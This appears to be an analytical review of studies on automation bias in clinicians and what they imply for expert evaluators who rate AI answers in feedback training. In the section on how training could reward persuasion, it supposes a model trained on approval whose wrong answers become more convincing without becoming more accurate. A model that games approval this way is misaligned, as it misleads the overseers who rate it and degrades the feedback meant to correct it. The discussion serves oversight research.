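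In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists in a German-led study judged 96 videos of real patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI coloured suspicious areas on the videos, and its errors were its own, not planted by the researchers.

Endoscopists made 1,034 decisions, answering before and after seeing the AI. When the AI was wrong, their correct answers fell from 70 of 154 (45%) to 55 (36%). When it was right, their correct answers rose from 640 of 880 (73%) to 715 (81%). The loss of about 10 points matches the loss from natural errors in the second Michigan experiment. Here too, clinicians working alone did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong.

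Experience did not appear to protect the endoscopists from incorrect AI advice. The four experts gave up 5 of the 18 correct answers that the AI contradicted (28%), and the 18 other endoscopists gave up 15 of 52 (29%), though these counts are small. Roser and colleagues state in their abstract that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In their table, however, the 9% is a share of all changed decisions, and covers only those where the AI was right. The endoscopists changed 31 of their 710 initially correct answers (about 4%) to incorrect ones. More errors came from ignoring good advice, since they stayed wrong in 154 cases where the AI was right. In later interviews, they often could give no reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right".

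*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in specialists seeing real patients at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report that included one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, two thirds of whom used the chatbot. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report.

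The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the doctors' notes on these patients from their notes on the others. It did no better than chance, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.57. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that they hadn't copied its text wholesale, but a doctor could accept the chatbot's diagnosis and still write a note that looks like any other.

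The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's note in 66.7% of the visits the researchers checked and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. Most of the remaining notes were blank. When doctors wrote a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. Either the chatbot was usually right or the doctors usually followed it. Hidden reports for the patients who didn't use the chatbot, like the hidden suggestions in the Spanish study, would have helped show which. The researchers also didn't measure what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

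The largest test in ordinary practice is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If they had relied on the AI so heavily that they missed many of the cancers it failed to flag, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. There was no sign of this, as the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did, as the British readers in the eye-tracking study did, but if so, the AI helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss.

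## What the trials imply for experts who judge AI reasoning

The clinicians in these trials judged AI advice to diagnose or treat a patient. AI developers also ask specialists to judge a model's answers to questions in their field, to improve or test the model. These experts approve an answer, score it or choose the better of two. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers use such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the original model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Developers also use ratings to select the best of several answers, to train filters that block unsafe ones and to test finished models.

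If an evaluator approves a wrong answer, training rewards it as it would a right one, and the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. A few specialists can have a large effect, since about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised field.

### What an expert's agreement is worth

The trial of GPT-4's advice to radiologists provides figures for a rough estimate of how many wrong answers would get through. If p is the share of a model's answers that are right, then

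share of agreed answers that are right = (p × agreement with right answers) ÷ (p × agreement with right answers + (1 − p) × agreement with wrong answers).

When GPT-4 gave a chain of thought, it was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial agreed with about 91% of its right diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones. When it gave a ranked list, its top diagnosis was right 65% of the time, and the radiologists agreed with about 88% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 100 answers in each format.

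| | Chain of thought | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 65 |
| Right answers the expert agrees with | 73 | 57 |
| Wrong answers the expert agrees with | 6 | 28 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 92% | 67% |

When an expert agrees with the chain of thought, the chance that the answer is right rises from 80% to 92%. Agreement with the list raises it only from 65% to 67%, so a developer who kept only the list answers that experts approved would have gained almost no accuracy.

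The 67% is approximate. Radiologists followed wrong lists 63% or 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, and different combinations of the published rates give results between 64% and 72%. The researchers may also have counted a list as right if any of its five entries was right. In that case the starting point is 80%, and the same agreement rates raise it only to between 81% and 85%. Either way, a radiologist's agreement with a list was weak evidence that the list was right.

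How strongly an expert's agreement indicates that an answer is right depends on how many times more often the expert agrees with right answers than with wrong ones. This ratio was about 3 for the chain of thought and about 1.1 for the list. Agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio, so odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1 with the chain of thought. Radiologists who saw a plain answer agreed with about 89% of right diagnoses and 28% of wrong ones, which is also a ratio of about 3, so their agreement was about as informative without the reasoning as with it.

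These rates may not apply to people who grade answers. Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as agreeing whenever the radiologist's own diagnosis matched GPT-4's, and many radiologists would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Some would have made the same mistake alone, as the Spanish family physicians did in 40% of the consultations where the AI was wrong and they couldn't see its suggestion. The radiologists were never asked whether GPT-4 was right, but evaluators have to decide whether an answer is right, often one they would not have thought of, and may approve it just because they can't find anything wrong with it.

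An expert's disagreement is also weaker evidence of an error than it seems. At the chain-of-thought agreement rates, an expert rejects about 21 answers in 100, and 7 of those are right. If the model were right 95% of the time and the agreement rates stayed the same, the expert would reject 12 in 100, and nearly 9 of those would be right. As a model improves, a rejected answer becomes more likely to be right.

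### How training could reward persuasion

At the chain-of-thought rates, experts approve about 79 answers in 100. Suppose a developer trains the model to win more approval, and the figure rises to 85. The model's accuracy could have risen from 80% to 90%. Or its accuracy could have stayed at 80% while its wrong answers became convincing enough to win approval 60% of the time instead of 30%. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these two outcomes. About 96% of the approved answers are right in the first case, but only 86% are in the second, which is worse than before the training.

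At the ranked-list rates, a model that became 10 points more accurate would receive less than one extra approval per 100 answers, because experts already approve most of its wrong answers.

None of the clinical trials trained a model on clinicians' approval, so this is only a calculation. On that calculation, the agreement rate for wrong answers matters much more in training than in a clinic, because an evaluator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may teach the model to repeat it, whereas a doctor who accepts one harms a single patient.

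### What carries over from clinicians to evaluators

Knowing the specific problem should matter for evaluators, as it did for clinicians. Incorrect AI readings of skin lesions reduced GPs' accuracy far more than dermatologists'. A developer who recruits doctors of any specialty to grade answers about skin cancer may therefore get judgements closer to the GPs' than the dermatologists'.

Evaluators also face errors that look like good answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam and added misleading details to some of the questions. The models' accuracy fell sharply on those questions, but their wrong answers still looked complete. The models explained their answers 93.2% of the time on the clean questions and 92.4% on the misleading ones. The final answer followed from the explanation 85.9% of the time on the clean questions and 84.6% on the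 misleading ones. An examiner who checked only that the reasoning was complete and led to the conclusion would have had almost no warning. To catch the errors, the examiner would have had to know which economic mechanism applied.

Time is short in both settings, and people seem to check the AI less carefully when they agree with it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), users read chains of reasoning, some of them flawed. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion examined the reasoning less closely and often went on trusting the model after missing an error. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice. Similarly, in the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes paused less often on images where they agreed with the AI. Evaluators who already believe a wrong conclusion are the least likely to find the error in the argument for it.

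### What doesn't carry over

A clinician has to decide what to do for a patient, while an evaluator's whole job is to grade a piece of writing and find its faults. Clinicians can examine the patient again, order a test or adapt a recommendation, as the sepsis physicians did. An evaluator usually has only the text and the case description, but has no patients waiting and may have an answer key, written criteria and colleagues who grade the same answer.

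Radiologists need the right diagnosis, while evaluators judge the reasoning, so the radiology trial is limited evidence about how well experts judge reasoning. The radiologists followed right diagnoses about equally often whether or not the accompanying reasoning was correct. That is sensible for a radiologist, since the patient benefits from the right diagnosis either way. An evaluator who did the same would be approving bad reasoning, but the trial doesn't show that the radiologists missed the faulty steps, or would have missed them if asked to look.

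The errors in the trials also differ from those a model would make after training on experts' approval. Researchers planted errors without first finding out which ones participants tended to miss, and GPT-4's natural errors came from a model that nobody had trained on those radiologists' approval. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and experts always catch half of these errors but approve the other half 60% of the time, which averages out at the 30% in the trial. Training will discourage the first kind of error, because experts never approve it. Even if the model replaces all 10 of those errors with right answers, it will still make the other 10, and experts will still approve 6 of them. They will then be approving 60% of the model's wrong answers, because the remaining errors are the ones they are bad at catching.

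Trials with planted errors may underestimate how often experts would approve wrong answers from a model trained on expert approval. The size of the difference is unknown because it depends on how many errors of each kind the model makes and how consistently evaluators miss them. Using evaluators who tend to miss different errors would help, since one may catch what another misses.

### How well specialists agree when they grade answers

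Several recent studies measured whether specialists who grade the same model answer reach the same verdict. Most use kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa corrects agreement between graders for chance, and the correction can be large. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, they agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, but kappa was 0.56 to 0.66. Two of the models answered only about 15% of questions correctly, and two graders who each accepted 15% of answers at random would agree about 75% of the time.

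Physicians agree more when they grade small, specific points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians break each ideal answer into separate criteria and link every medical claim to a passage in a published source. Three other physicians made 1,296 judgements about whether one model's answers met the criteria. Their average kappa was 0.81, but it was only 0.48 to 0.69 for criteria about applying the evidence to the particular patient. Expert readers should add the most at that step, because anyone can compare a quoted guideline with the original, but deciding whether it fits the patient takes clinical judgement.

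Models also often fail at this step. The ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested got nearly every question about the content of guidelines right, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the available points on cases built from real laboratory reports. Specialists can therefore grade models more consistently on what the models already do well than on what they do badly.

A single overall score seems harder to agree on. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a study by Mehandru and others in which physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. That measure counts a one-point difference as disagreement, so the figure isn't comparable with the kappas above.

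Jafari and colleagues found much worse agreement in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages from people in distress. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rating factors, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on responses about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

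In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach, so they weren't being careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement, and that adding more raters won't remove the disagreement. Unlike the radiologists, who could be wrong about a diagnosis, the psychiatrists had no agreed right answer, so a developer can't count how many errors they approved.

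### Errors that graders miss

Agreement among graders doesn't prove they are right, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool all of them. In *EngTrace* (2025), three engineering specialists each read 137 model answers that the benchmark had marked as wrong, and they agreed very closely on how to classify the errors (kappa = 0.91). In some readings, though, the specialist found no error. Either the specialist missed it or the benchmark had marked a good answer wrong, and the high agreement doesn't show which.

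In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how good writing can accompany wrong conclusions. Clinicians scored the reasoning of GPT-4o-mini and a specialised medical model on 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. In the version with the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision was 0.45 out of 1, while GPT-4o-mini's score for communication stayed at 0.88. The clinicians also gave GPT-4o-mini more than half marks for the depth of its justifications when its diagnosis was wrong.

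These clinicians did notice the wrong diagnoses, and their scores were consistent with one another. But the researchers had established the right diagnosis for each case in advance, and an evaluator without it would find it much harder to judge whether an answer is correct separately from how well it is argued. Developers often want expert ratings because they have no answer key.

In the closest test of how experts approve AI answers without an answer key, primary care physicians took part in a simulated exercise, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. All but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.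 If a model were right 80% of the time, and evaluators approved 91% of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones, about 85% of the approved answers would be right, compared with 92% in the radiologists' example.

Physicians can do much better when they know what to compare the text with. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which mentioned a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that note removed the false detail, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also left out details in six cases, but the physicians omitted the same items in 58% of the notes they wrote by hand, so those details may not have mattered much. This was a single false detail in one set of notes, and a claim about a splint is easier to check than a diagnosis argued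 from ambiguous findings.

Developers could use AI models as graders instead, but these have the same weakness. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four models 142 outputs that the clinicians had scored very low, together with the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of them, and the specialised medical model passed every one it managed to score. In one case, the medical model's reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but its final answer placed the blockage further along, in the first part of the intestine. The AI graders gave this output full marks, while the clinicians gave it none. All four graders were small models, and larger ones may do better. Three newer AI graders in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* agreed with an expert on 93% to 95% of 552 criteria. However, each criterion covered whether an answer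 contained a particular point, which is much easier to judge than whether a whole argument holds.

### Whether to show the reasoning

If written reasoning makes wrong answers more convincing, developers could hide it from users. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers actively discourage asking models for reasons that users will read. They do not object to a chain of thought that makes a model more accurate or helps developers monitor it.

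They argue in part that the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of it, sometimes written by a smaller model. Reasoning that reads like a person's thinking can lead users to believe the model understands, and if they also believe computers are more objective than people, they may defer to it. Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

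The more important argument for evaluators is that an accurate account of a model's reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. A model could describe exactly how it arrived at a wrong answer, and the reader might still believe the answer. Lack and colleagues see no evidence that faithful explanations would make people reject more wrong answers. They also compare AI with drugs, some of which doctors prescribe without knowing exactly how they work because clinical studies show that patients benefit. Hospitals could judge an AI system on the same kind of evidence.

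Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior researcher on the dermatology study of lay people and physicians, and two co-authors took a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Lack and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that common explanation methods may fail to make individual decisions transparent or reveal bias, and are no substitute for rigorous validation. In 2021 these methods were mostly heatmaps and feature lists, but the argument applies to any explanation that nobody has tested for its effect on users when the AI is wrong.

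Others, including Spitzer and colleagues, value reasoning because a specialist can check it. But Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge research showing that explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so they are of little use for verifying its reasoning. A reader can still check whether each statement about the patient is true, even if the model reached the diagnosis another way.

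The evidence doesn't fully support either side. Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and rely mostly on studies of older kinds of explanation. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning did no worse at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw a plain answer, so the trial gives no safety reason to hide the reasoning, but little reason to rely on it.

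Reviewers would benefit from seeing the evidence behind an answer as well as the argument for it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with electronic health records and asked six AI models to find them. Given only the agent's final answer, the models flagged 56% of the correct records as unsafe. Seeing the health record data made them much better at telling faulty records from correct ones. The agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing clinical values the agent had misreported. AI judges may not behave like doctors, but a doctor could plausibly also accept a number from a confident summary without checking the chart.

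An experiment could settle much of this dispute for evaluators. Specialists would approve or reject the same answers, some of them wrong, shown with the AI's reasoning, with the source data, or with neither. The useful measure would be the ratio of the approval rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones, because reasoning that raised both rates by the same proportion would not help specialists tell right answers from wrong ones.

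### Rules that depend on expert review

American law exempts software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. This guidance, which is not legally binding, dates from 29 January and replaces a version issued three weeks earlier.

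The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing information. This includes reasons for the individual recommendation, but much of it is evidence about validation, which Ghassemi and her co-authors would want.

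The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the review condition, because it expects urgency to worsen automation bias and leave professionals too little time to check the output. National Law Review notes that this could cover many areas of health care, so developers of such software run a higher risk that the FDA will treat the tools as medical devices.

Software that analyses medical images, like the X-ray, mammogram and skin-lesion systems in the trials, remains a device however well it explains its output. So does software that gives recommendations to patients, which fits the finding that lay people followed wrong advice most when it came with written reasons. The exemption from device status matters more for tools like the antidepressant recommender, or a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a written case. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether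 users can review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians reject wrong ones.

The guidance also favours lists of options over single recommendations. A prioritised list counts as support for the professional's judgement, while a specific directive normally doesn't, although the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the trials, however, radiologists followed more wrong diagnoses from ranked lists than from single answers, and sepsis physicians coped better with poor advice when they saw one recommendation. Neither result is firm enough to justify reversing the rule, but the assumption behind it, that a list leaves the choice to the doctor, needs testing even though it seems reasonable.

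Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act as passed in 2024 classes medical devices with AI as high-risk if they need an outside assessment. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

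Awareness that AI can err is a weak safeguard by itself, since even the AI-trained physicians in Lahore scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it. A developer could measure it as the trials did, by mixing wrong outputs with right ones and counting how many of each the overseers accept.

The FDA guidance and Article 14 concern people who use a finished system, and neither sets a standard for the specialists whose ratings shape a model during training. Developers who rely on those specialists seldom publish the figures needed to judge the ratings. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training with human feedback, most of which don't report how often raters agreed with one another.
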